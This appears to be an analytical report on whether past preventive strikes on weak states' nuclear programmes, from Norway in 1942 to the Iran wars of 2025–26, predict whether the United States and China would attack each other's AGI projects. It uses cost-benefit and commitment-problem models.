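# Preventive strikes on weak states as evidence about AI competition

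## The question, the terms and the two arguments

States have several times used force to keep another state from building nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and air strikes have since destroyed nuclear facilities in Syria and Iran. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons, and none could do its attackers as much damage as a war between great powers would. The Soviet Union and China also had to build a first bomb, and American officials considered attacking both, but no attack came. No government since then has bombed a great power's nuclear programme to stop it.

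The United States and China are competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important kinds of work as well as people can. If either government came to think that the other was close to something much more dangerous than a few hundred extra warheads, it might consider attacking the data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers behind it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the policy institute RAND, calls this the pathway to conflict most relevant to the AGI race in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Great powers have left each other's nuclear programmes alone. How strongly this suggests that they would also leave AGI programmes alone depends on why they held back and whether the same reason would apply to AGI.

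### Terms

Politicians often use "preemptive" for any attack that comes before the enemy's, as the American National Security Strategy of 2002 did. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by Mueller and four co-authors, uses the word in its older, narrower sense, for an attack by a state that believes its adversary is about to attack and would rather hit first than be hit. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example. A preventive attack answers a less immediate threat. The attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move against it, for instance when the enemy acquires a powerful new weapon. Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were both preventive. A truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence under international law, but a preventive one usually does not.

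An attack on an AGI project would normally be preventive, because the rival would be building a system rather than massing its forces. But a government that expected its rival to finish the system within weeks and use it at once might describe its own attack as preemptive, perhaps sincerely.

Mueller's chapter uses "preventive attack" more broadly than the 2006 study, covering cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as well as missiles. The broader definition makes the historical record harder to check. It is easy to establish that nobody has bombed a great power's nuclear programme, but much harder to rule out that someone has secretly damaged one, since good sabotage can pass for an accident.

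Political scientists usually use two linked ideas to explain why a state would fight over something that has not happened yet. The first is a power shift, a change in relative strength that will let one state demand more in future. The second is the commitment problem. The rising state might promise not to use its new strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so war now can look better to the declining state than bargaining later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sets out how AI could make the problem worse. American restraint today gives Beijing little evidence of how Washington would behave with vastly more power, and the officials who made a promise may have left office by the time it has to be kept.

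In this report, a great power is a state able to fight a major war against any other state. Since the 1960s the main examples have all had nuclear weapons. A weak state is one that has no nuclear weapons and cannot do an attacker damage on the scale of a great-power war. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. North Korea is therefore neither a great power nor a weak state as defined here.

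Second-strike capability means nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say it played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon explains, a state could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army, so a state's safety depended largely on its size and wealth. He compares the great-power wars of that time to wrestling matches, and crises between nuclear-armed states to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a side with a larger army.

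Authors define AGI in different ways, and the definition affects how frightening a rival's project looks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Mueller adds that the system must be able to improve itself without human help. Fearon uses the term for everything from today's models to a hypothetical superintelligence, so that his argument covers all of them. Self-improvement raises the stakes most, because it could turn a small lead into a large one.

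Governments might fear that AI competition will end with one state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest add that the state must be able to keep this position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is achievable, but note that foreign governments may worry about it anyway.

### The cost argument

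The case for expecting restraint has four steps.

1. A state attacks a rival's programme when it expects to gain more than it loses.
2. Against nuclear-armed rivals, the expected loss has always been prohibitive.
3. AI does not change this.
4. So attacks by the United States and China on each other's AI development remain unlikely.

In the opening step, the state attacks if p × q × L > C, where L is the harm that the rival's new capability could do, q is the chance that the harm would occur, p is the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation and escalation. RAND covers the same considerations with two quantities: how certain the state is that the adversary will otherwise attack it, and how much the state would benefit from striking first. C should also include political costs. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive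 attack on Egypt, despite considerable military advantages, because the political cost was too high.

The claim about prohibitive costs needs to specify which period it covers. While the Soviet Union was building its first bomb in the late 1940s, it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it was protected mainly by the prospect of a very large conventional war. "Prohibitive" could include that case, or it could apply only to the decades after both the United States and the Soviet Union had secure arsenals. The second reading is closer to the situation of the United States and China today, since each would be attacking a country that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

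Fearon gives the fullest defence of the claim that AI changes nothing essential. He argues that AGI could end mutual vulnerability only by giving its owner a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons all at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. A nearly perfect defence would have to stop both missiles and bombs smuggled into a port. He thinks neither is likely without something like mind control.

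If he is right, C stays high because the state whose AI project is attacked can still retaliate. L stays limited because a country that reached AGI first still could not safely invade or easily coerce a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival has less to gain from stopping it. Fearon bases this conclusion far more on how retaliation works than on any count of past strikes. It would stand even if the historical record were empty, provided retaliation works as he describes.

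Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that even an attempt by superintelligent AI to disable an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that decisive victories between great powers would stay hard to win because armies adapt to each other, so preventive conflict over AGI "should be unlikely", provided policymakers see things the same way. Burdette and Demelash also put the probability of war low in absolute terms. Mueller raises the possibility that China would not want to attack if its leaders expected to copy American advances quickly and put them to better use.

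### The stakes argument

The reply also runs in four steps.

1. The record holds few cases.
2. The strikes in it were cheap ones, against weak states.
3. What leaders fear from a rival's AGI may exceed what they feared from one more nuclear arsenal.
4. So they may accept costs that earlier leaders refused.

If states attack only where they would lose little, a list of their attacks is a selected sample. It shows what states do when the losses are small, but not the greatest loss that a badly frightened government would accept.

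Patell and Guest describe the fear most explicitly. They use "trampling" to mean the United States exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They write that a government that expected this could see the risk of nuclear war "as a price worth paying". A rival's nuclear arsenal is a different kind of threat because a state can build its own arsenal and then live in mutual vulnerability, as the superpowers did, whereas a trampled state has no means left to respond.

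Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers facing the prospect of subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Mueller adds that even if a disarming first strike were technically impossible, leaders who believed a rival could launch one might still attack.

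According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, has argued that if China seems about to reach AGI first, the United States should try to sabotage its systems. He lists missiles and bombs as the last resort and the most dangerous option. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in expecting threats of sabotage between rivals to become a standing form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of published opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

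The stakes argument has a timing problem. An attack meant to stop AGI must come before AGI exists, when the rival's nuclear forces still work. This is true even if AGI would one day make those forces useless. The argument therefore requires either leaders who will run the full nuclear risk or a method of attack that is much less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation. Stokes prefers cyberattack, which is a method of the second kind.

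### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept the inequality, but they disagree about what explains the record, how far it generalizes, and which values in the inequality AI changes.

People who make the cost argument attribute the absence of strikes on great powers to a very high C, but a modest L would also explain it. Suppose C is 100 for a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, in some unit of expected harm. The state would not attack whether stopping the rival's latest weapon was worth 20 or 90. If AGI is 1.5 times as frightening as that weapon, stopping it is worth 30 in the first case and 135 in the second, and the state attacks only in the second. Both cases produce the same record before AGI, so we can't tell from the absence of attacks which one we are in. Minutes of what officials thought they stood to lose could help, and they exist for several historical episodes.

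The forecast depends on the comparison class, the set of past cases it is drawn from. If an American AI project is one more strategic programme in a nuclear-armed country, the relevant cases are those of the nuclear age, which include no strikes. If it is a threat to a great power's survival or standing, the older preventive wars that Mazarr has in mind also count, and a strike looks more likely. Neither class is obviously right, because the older wars were between states that could not destroy each other within hours, and the nuclear cases involved a weapon that did not overturn the balance between the superpowers.

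The dispute over values is mostly about L, particularly whose estimate of it counts. Fearon estimates what AGI could really do to a nuclear-armed state. Mueller is interested in what leaders will think it could do. The two may differ for years, because nobody can test in advance what AGI could do. People can also disagree about q. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to trample others. A rival has to be fairly sure of all three for q to be large. If it gave each a probability of one half, with each estimate conditional on the ones before it, q would be one eighth.

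## The strikes carried out, 1942 to 2026

The number of strikes on nuclear programmes depends on what counts as one. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, analysed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, including wartime raids. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, wrote that there had arguably been three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: on the Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied Germany, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

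The table uses the broad count and groups related raids. Most of its entries up to 2007 come from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of strikes that governments carried out or seriously considered.

| Attacker | Target | Year | War already under way? | Target's ability to retaliate | Attacker's losses | What the strike achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
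| Britain, the United States, Norwegian saboteurs | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | 1942–44 | Yes | Very high, but Germany was already using it | The commando party of 1942 | Cut production for some months; sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | 1980 | Yes | High for a neighbour, but already in use | None known | Minor damage |
| Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | 1981 | No | Low; Iraq was busy fighting Iran | None | Destroyed the reactor; later effect disputed |
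| Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | From 1984 | Yes | High for a neighbour, but already in use | No separate figure | Damaged an unfinished plant |
| United States and allies | Tuwaitha and other sites, Iraq | 1991 | Yes | Limited; Scud missiles | Part of wider war losses | Heavy damage to some sites; missed others |
| United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | 1993 | No, but the 1991 ceasefire terms were in dispute | Low | None | Set back one method of enrichment |
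| United States, Britain | Iraqi weapons sites | 1998 | No, same dispute | Low | None | Apparently hit one site of nuclear relevance |
| Israel | al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2007 | No | Some missiles, which Syria did not use | None | Destroyed the reactor |
| Israel, then the United States | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites, Iran | June 2025 | No, though Israel and Iran had exchanged fire in 2024 | Moderate; missiles, allied militias, the Strait of Hormuz | About 30 dead in Israel; no American deaths | Destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants; inspections stopped |
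| United States, Israel | Iran's leadership, armed forces and nuclear sites | From 28 February 2026 | No; a ceasefire had held since June 2025 | The same means, used much more fully | 23 American service members dead; $48.3 billion by 13 November, before damage to bases | Further damage; the enriched uranium remains unaccounted for |

Some of these attacks had little to do with preventing a bomb. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. The United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah to punish Baghdad for obstructing UN inspectors. Without those and the 1998 strikes, the preventive cases are the attacks in Norway, the two raids on Osirak, the 1991 bombing, al-Kibar and the two campaigns against Iran.

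### Osirak and al-Kibar

France supplied the Osirak reactor for peaceful research, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But Israel regarded it as Iraq's route to a bomb. Israeli officials proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977, but Iran was not interested until Saddam Hussein invaded it in September 1980. Days later, Iranian jets returning from another raid bombed the reactor but barely damaged it. Israel's air force destroyed it in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

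Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. In the inequality p × q × L > C, Begin put L about as high as a leader can put it, but C was also low. Iraq shares no border with Israel and was already at war. Fuhrmann records that Libya tried to organise a retaliatory raid on Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest. The consequences for Israel were mostly diplomatic, since many governments saw an attack on a safeguarded reactor as an attack on the safeguards too. The raid shows that Begin would act on a fear of annihilation when C was low, but not how much higher C could have been before he held back.

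The bombing of Al-Kibar had even milder consequences. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but that striking a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would cause severe blowback. He declined, and Israel bombed the reactor itself in September 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep IAEA inspectors from learning more. Few leaders condemned the raid. Bush seems to have overestimated the backlash, at least against Israel, though an American raid might have drawn more protest.

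### The twelve days of June 2025

Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria, which had each concentrated their work at one main site. Iran had several enrichment plants, including one deep under a mountain at Fordow, and people who could rebuild them. Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear facilities, military sites, senior officials and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June. According to *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (Horschig, 2025), American forces used fourteen 30,000-pound bunker-buster bombs and several cruise missiles in an 18-hour operation.

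The United States and Israel disagreed about how urgent the threat was. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, while Israeli officials argued that the programme had passed a critical threshold. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, but legally such a breach fell well short of an imminent attack. Just Security's *The Day After U.S. Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2025) concluded that without a valid claim of self-defence the strikes might count as preventive, "placing them on uncertain legal footing at best".

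According to the same article, Iran could respond by firing missiles and drones, calling on allied militias, disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, launching cyberattacks or leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran did fire missiles at Israel throughout the campaign, and at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, but it left the strait open. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. Russia and China condemned the American strikes, Britain and Australia supported them, and Japan and India did neither. Horschig thought many governments tolerated the operation because it was so limited, and she read the quiet that followed as a sign that it had calmed the region.

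There were no strikes for the next eight months, and the outside world lost sight of the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to the text of the agency's latest report on Iran, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed procedures for resuming inspections in Cairo on 9 September. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the same day that the agency's governing board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium.

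### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a much larger air war, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump has long said that its purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (Perkovich, 2026) describes much broader demands: that Iran stop all nuclear fuel work, surrender its enriched uranium and its ballistic missiles, end clerical rule and abandon its regional allies. So the war was partly a preventive strike on a nuclear programme and partly an attempt to break or replace a government.

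The heaviest fighting ended in April. In June the United States and Iran announced a preliminary deal that left the nuclear programme for later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*). By mid-July new American strikes and Iranian attacks on shipping had wrecked the deal, and the United States restored its blockade of Iran's ports (AP, 2026, *US military restores blockade in response to Iran’s attacks on ships*). In early December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iran's top security official said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions in full.

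**Military costs.** A Pentagon official told senators that the Iran war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November, covering munitions, replacement equipment and operations (NDTV, *Iran War Has Cost Over $48 Billion*). The largest item the Pentagon has disclosed is replacing munitions, estimated at $29 billion (Reuters, cited in DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War*). The total excludes damage to American bases, which Pentagon sources estimate at $5 billion to $15 billion (Shelton, *US-Iran War Cost Crosses $48 Billion*). The blockade adds about $32.5 million each day it continues.

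The Pentagon has recorded 23 deaths among American service members in the region, 11 of them from enemy fire. By late October enemy fire had wounded another 865, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump claims US hasn't 'lost a soldier in five months'*. Six of the dead were army reservists killed by an undetected drone in Kuwait on 1 March. Army investigators wrote that Iran's first wave was "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general counted 81 American aircraft, including drones, lost or damaged by the end of June.

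**Economic costs.** Iran has disrupted Gulf oil shipments, which it refrained from doing in 2025. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that oil still cost over 30 percent more than before the war and that the British navy's shipping monitors had logged at least 17 attacks on vessels in November. Oil flows from the Gulf had nearly returned to pre-war levels in October, then fell by about 20 percent in the first half of November. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen have attacked Saudi oil infrastructure. Dumbacher's *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* notes that Iran itself has struck gas export facilities in Qatar and data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Iran's security chief has since threatened American-owned data centres in the region if the United States strikes again.

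The war's diplomatic damage is harder to measure. Perkovich argues that the war casts doubt on the NPT's role as a pillar of international security, because the treaty promised security to states that gave up nuclear weapons. He also asks whether China and Russia will now feel free to stop their own neighbours by force. Dumbacher expects other states with some nuclear material to hide their work rather than admit inspectors. At home, Trump began the war without Congress's approval, and his party lost both houses in the November elections, though it is unclear how much the war contributed.

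The best account of Iran's programme is the IAEA's report of 13 November, which mostly describes what the agency cannot find out. Before June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent needed for a bomb. Dumbacher estimates that this is enough for roughly twelve weapons. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of that uranium, and they do not know where some 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material is. They have visited only the Bushehr power station. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched uranium had stayed near Isfahan.

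Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 and that no inspector has entered. The June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, but it does not claim that Iran is making a weapon.

### Is Iran still a cheap case?

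In June 2025 the United States lost nobody and stopped after a day. Israel lost more, but far less than it would have in a full war. The 2026 war is harder to classify, which matters a good deal because the stakes argument depends on the record containing only cases in which the attacker lost little.

The 2026 war is expensive compared with every earlier peacetime strike, and no attacker since 1981 had suffered comparable losses for bombing a nuclear programme. It is still small compared with a great-power war. The administration has requested a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, a 40 percent rise, which implies about $1.07 trillion for 2026. The war's $48.3 billion cost is about 4.5 percent of that. Iran still fits the definition of a weak state.

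However, selection depends on the losses leaders expect before they attack, which may be much smaller than the losses that follow. A government that watched June 2025 had some reason to expect another short campaign and a restrained reply. If Washington reasoned that way, then in 2026 it expected light losses and was mistaken, and the case tells us more about miscalculation than about willingness to accept heavy losses. But the danger to shipping was already known. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might answer an attack by closing the strait. In 2025 Just Security had suggested that Iran might hold back because closing it would bring on a clash that could threaten the regime's survival. The air war killed the supreme leader in its opening phase, which probably removed much of that reason, because the regime's survival was already at stake.

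Washington's actions after the costs became plain may be better evidence. It kept up the blockade and turned away from a deal, which suggests that it will tolerate a long and moderately expensive conflict with a state that cannot threaten its existence. But as of early December it had not resumed large-scale strikes. Trump said that Middle Eastern governments had asked him not to escalate. The Associated Press reported that Prime Minister Netanyahu came close to ordering new Israeli attacks but stopped when he could not get American support. His office denied this. CBS News quoted Trump as saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

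The war in Iran therefore raises the worst consequences that a government has faced for a preventive strike from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars in costs and an energy crisis. This weakens the claim that states attack only when they expect no serious retaliation. Attacking a nuclear-armed great power would still have far worse consequences, and the war provides no evidence about strikes whose consequences would fall between these two levels.

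### Do strikes delay a programme?

Researchers have long argued over p, the chance that an attack prevents the harm. Kreps and Fuhrmann took a middle position, finding that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, American planners left some Iraqi facilities untouched because they did not know the facilities existed. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks worked best long before the threat was imminent, which is when international law gives them the least support.

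Israel's raid on Osirak is the most disputed case. Its defenders say it destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear effort. Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq never meant the reactor to produce plutonium for weapons, but wanted the know-how it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor free of inspections. In her account, the raid led to a far more focused and determined effort, and Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 war interrupted it.

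Both accounts could be partly right. After the raid France refused to give Iraq any more nuclear help, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit for the attacker. Iraq may have lost its easiest route to a bomb and gained a stronger motive to find another. The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. If Saddam was going to pursue a bomb anyway, the raid deprived him of a useful reactor and a supplier. If he was still undecided, the raid may have persuaded him to pursue one. The timing of the programme's growth doesn't settle this, since Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the decade and had other reasons to want a bomb.

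Braut-Hegghammer suggests more generally that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with one imported reactor may find rebuilding too expensive, and suppliers may stay away. If a state is partway to making its own fuel, an attack could either slow its programme or speed it up. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has scientists and officials with a stake in doing so, so an attack may speed it towards a bomb. Syria, which did not rebuild al-Kibar, fits the early end of this scale. She placed Iran at the advanced end and warned in 2011 that attacking it could speed up its development of a weapon.

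In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps were also doubtful about bombing Iran, pointing to its scattered facilities, the likelihood of secret ones and its ability to rebuild. American and Israeli bombing in 2025 and 2026 wrecked most of the known enrichment capacity, more physical damage than these warnings might have suggested. But the hidden parts of the program remain a problem, much as Fuhrmann and Kreps feared. The attackers have not secured the uranium, and inspectors who used to visit Iranian sites almost daily are now shut out of nearly all of them.

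Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but eight months later he cited the same programme as his reason for going to war. Dumbacher concludes that no air war can eliminate it without ground troops. That seems right for the stored uranium, which is small enough to move and hide. Her critics could fairly answer that Iran has no known bomb, and that a delay of a few years would be worth something. Whether there has been such a delay will remain uncertain until inspectors return.

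### Targets that do not fit the pattern

None of the countries attacked in the table had nuclear weapons, but they were not all weak, contrary to the usual summary of this record. Germany in 1942 was one of the strongest military powers in the world, and the heavy water plant in Norway was believed to be the main bottleneck in its nuclear weapons programme. British commandos failed to reach the plant that year, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in a Norwegian lake.

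Iran and Iraq were not weak relative to each other, either. Their war killed at least 500,000 people. But all of these raids took place when the two sides were already doing each other as much harm as they could, so one more raid added little to the retaliation the attacker could expect. The record supports only the narrower claim that no government has opened a war by striking the nuclear programme of a state that could retaliate on the scale of a great-power war.

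Three other episodes come closer to an attack on a nuclear-armed state. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, but missed by a wide margin. Israel was by then generally believed to have nuclear weapons. This was not a preventive strike, because Iraq was not trying to stop Israel from acquiring a capability and American-led forces were already bombing Iraq. It does count against any claim that nuclear weapons deter all attacks on nuclear sites, since Iraq was much weaker than Israel and fired anyway. Israel did not retaliate.

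On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to attack air bases as far away as Siberia, and destroyed or damaged a number of long-range bombers. Some of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, which makes this the most serious attack on part of a great power's nuclear forces to date. It was not a preventive strike either, because Ukraine wanted to stop attacks that were already happening. Russia had been using such bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine for more than three years. The raid did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, most of which are on land-based missiles and submarines. Russia answered with conventional strikes. The raid complicates the cost argument because it shows that a country without nuclear weapons can hit strategic targets deep inside a nuclear-armed one and survive. But Ukraine was already fighting for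 its existence, and had much less to lose from escalation than the United States or China would in peacetime.

Iran has fired missiles at Israel in both recent wars. In June 2025 one hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, a civilian research centre with old ties to Israel's nuclear programme. Even a missile aimed at Dimona would belong in the same category as Iraq's Scud attacks, because Israel's arsenal has existed for decades and Iran was replying to an attack on its own territory.

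## The cost-benefit logic said to explain the record

The usual explanation of this record is that attackers could bomb Iraq, Syria or Iran with little loss to themselves, while bombing the Soviet Union or China would have been ruinous. This is plausible but incomplete, because bombing also hurts the target, usually far more than it hurts the attacker. The target should therefore be willing to give something up to avoid an attack, and the attacker should prefer a deal that brings the same result without the risk. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. The puzzle remains even if the attacker expects to gain more than it loses, because some deal would still leave both sides better off than fighting.

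Fearon finds two explanations for war that hold even if both governments are rational. One is that they misjudge each other, since each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, which explains preventive war.

### Why the target cannot buy peace

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute an oil field that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. B is stronger and would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take both years' revenue. B therefore expects 130 from fighting (70 percent of 200, minus 10) and A expects 50. Together they expect 180 from war, 20 less than the field yields in peace. Any deal that gives B between 130 and 150 and A the rest is at least as good for both as a war.

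Now suppose that A is building a weapon that will raise its own chance of winning to 80 percent next year. B could then expect only 10 from a war over the second year's revenue, so A can take 90 and leave B 10. Even if A hands over everything the field earns this year, B ends up with 110, and it could have had 130 by attacking at once. A would gladly promise B 40 of next year's revenue as well as all of this year's, since A would then keep 60 instead of the 50 it expects from an immediate war. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise next year.

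In this example, B attacks only if A's chances are about to rise above 60 percent. If the weapon raised them only to 50 percent, B could count on 40 next year, and A could avoid war by giving B 90 or more this year.

Fearon stresses that the declining state, B, fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, so it need not fear that A will attack. In his example, the 1991 Gulf War, even an Iraq that had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over oil. Similarly, a government can think a nuclear attack by a rival very unlikely and still expect to lose a lot from the rival's nuclear programme, because it will have to give way in disputes that it used to win.

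Better intelligence would not help A and B either, because they already agree about who is stronger and by how much, and neither is lying. Fearon does think states can avoid such a war when the rising state can hand over or limit the source of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory often let its rivals make compensating gains, which reduced their reason to attack. The United States sought a similar limit when it demanded that Iran surrender its enriched uranium. A state that accepts such a demand prevents the shift in power, so its rivals don't have to trust a promise about how it would use the weapon later.

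Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the condition in a more general form. Let Δ be the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning, and d the fraction of the disputed prize that a war would destroy for good. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an expected rise of about 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to justify preventive war. If it would destroy a quarter, the rise has to exceed 33 points. If it would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This cost argument does not depend on nuclear weapons.

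The result depends on treating war as lasting destruction. Fearon instead gives war a one-off cost, which many years of better terms can outweigh for a patient state. In his model, if B values each year at 95 percent of the one before, it would fight a war costing ten years of the disputed revenue just to stop A's chance of winning from rising from 30 to 35 percent. That is hard to believe of a real government. Powell criticises a related model because the cost of war almost vanishes as states grow more patient. A war between nuclear-armed powers would do damage that lasts for generations, so Powell's version suits such a war better.

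Powell also shows that a large advantage to striking first works in the same way, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Bargaining fails for much the same reason before preemptive attacks as before preventive ones, though lawyers treat the two very differently.

A shift in power does not make war automatic. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army enough to run serious risks, but Fearon thinks they still hoped Russia would back down. In his view, the fear made war more likely in combination with other causes. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that preventive motives rarely cause wars by themselves.

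### A rule for deciding whether to strike

The commitment problem explains why a deal may not be available. A government still has to decide whether a strike is better than living with the rival's new capability. The opening section wrote this as p × q × L > C, with the whole cost in one number. Splitting the cost shows where restraint comes from. The rule below is this report's own simplification, not a published model, and it writes s instead of p, because p usually means the chance of winning a war. A government strikes when

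s × q × L > K + r × N.

The table applies it to two targets. All the numbers are invented.

| | Meaning | Weak target | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Loss if the rival gains the capability and exploits it | 100 | 100 |
| q | Chance that it does | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| s | Share of that risk that a strike removes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| K | Direct cost of the strike, including political cost | 2 | 10 |
| r | Chance of large retaliation | 0.05 | 0.1 |
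| N | Loss from that retaliation | 20 | 1,000 |
| s × q × L | Expected gain | 15 | 9 |
| K + r × N | Expected cost | 3 | 110 |

L and q are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the strike and its consequences. A great power probably has more sites, better defences and more people who can rebuild, which is why s is lower.

The expected benefit of striking the weak target is five times the cost. Striking the great power costs about twelve times the expected benefit, and 100 of the 110 in expected cost comes from a one-in-ten chance of large retaliation. With the other numbers unchanged, L would have to exceed about 1,220 (110 divided by 0.09) before a strike made sense. A leader would therefore have to fear the rival's new capability more than the retaliation, which would cost 1,000, because the strike lowers the chance of losing L by 9 percentage points and raises the chance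 of losing N by 10.

The answer for the weak target is also robust, because the chance of retaliation would have to reach 65 percent before the expected cost equaled the expected gain. But it can still be wrong. If a leader assumes a 5 percent chance and large retaliation follows, the cost is 22 against an expected gain of 15. Something like this may have happened to the United States in Iran in 2026, although its losses there were also larger than the weak-target column allows for.

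The rule treats s as positive, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right that the 1981 raid made Iraq more determined to get a bomb, s was negative and the raid was a mistake however small K was. The rule also assumes that one strike is enough. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it eight months later over the same programme, so it incurred K and risked retaliation twice.

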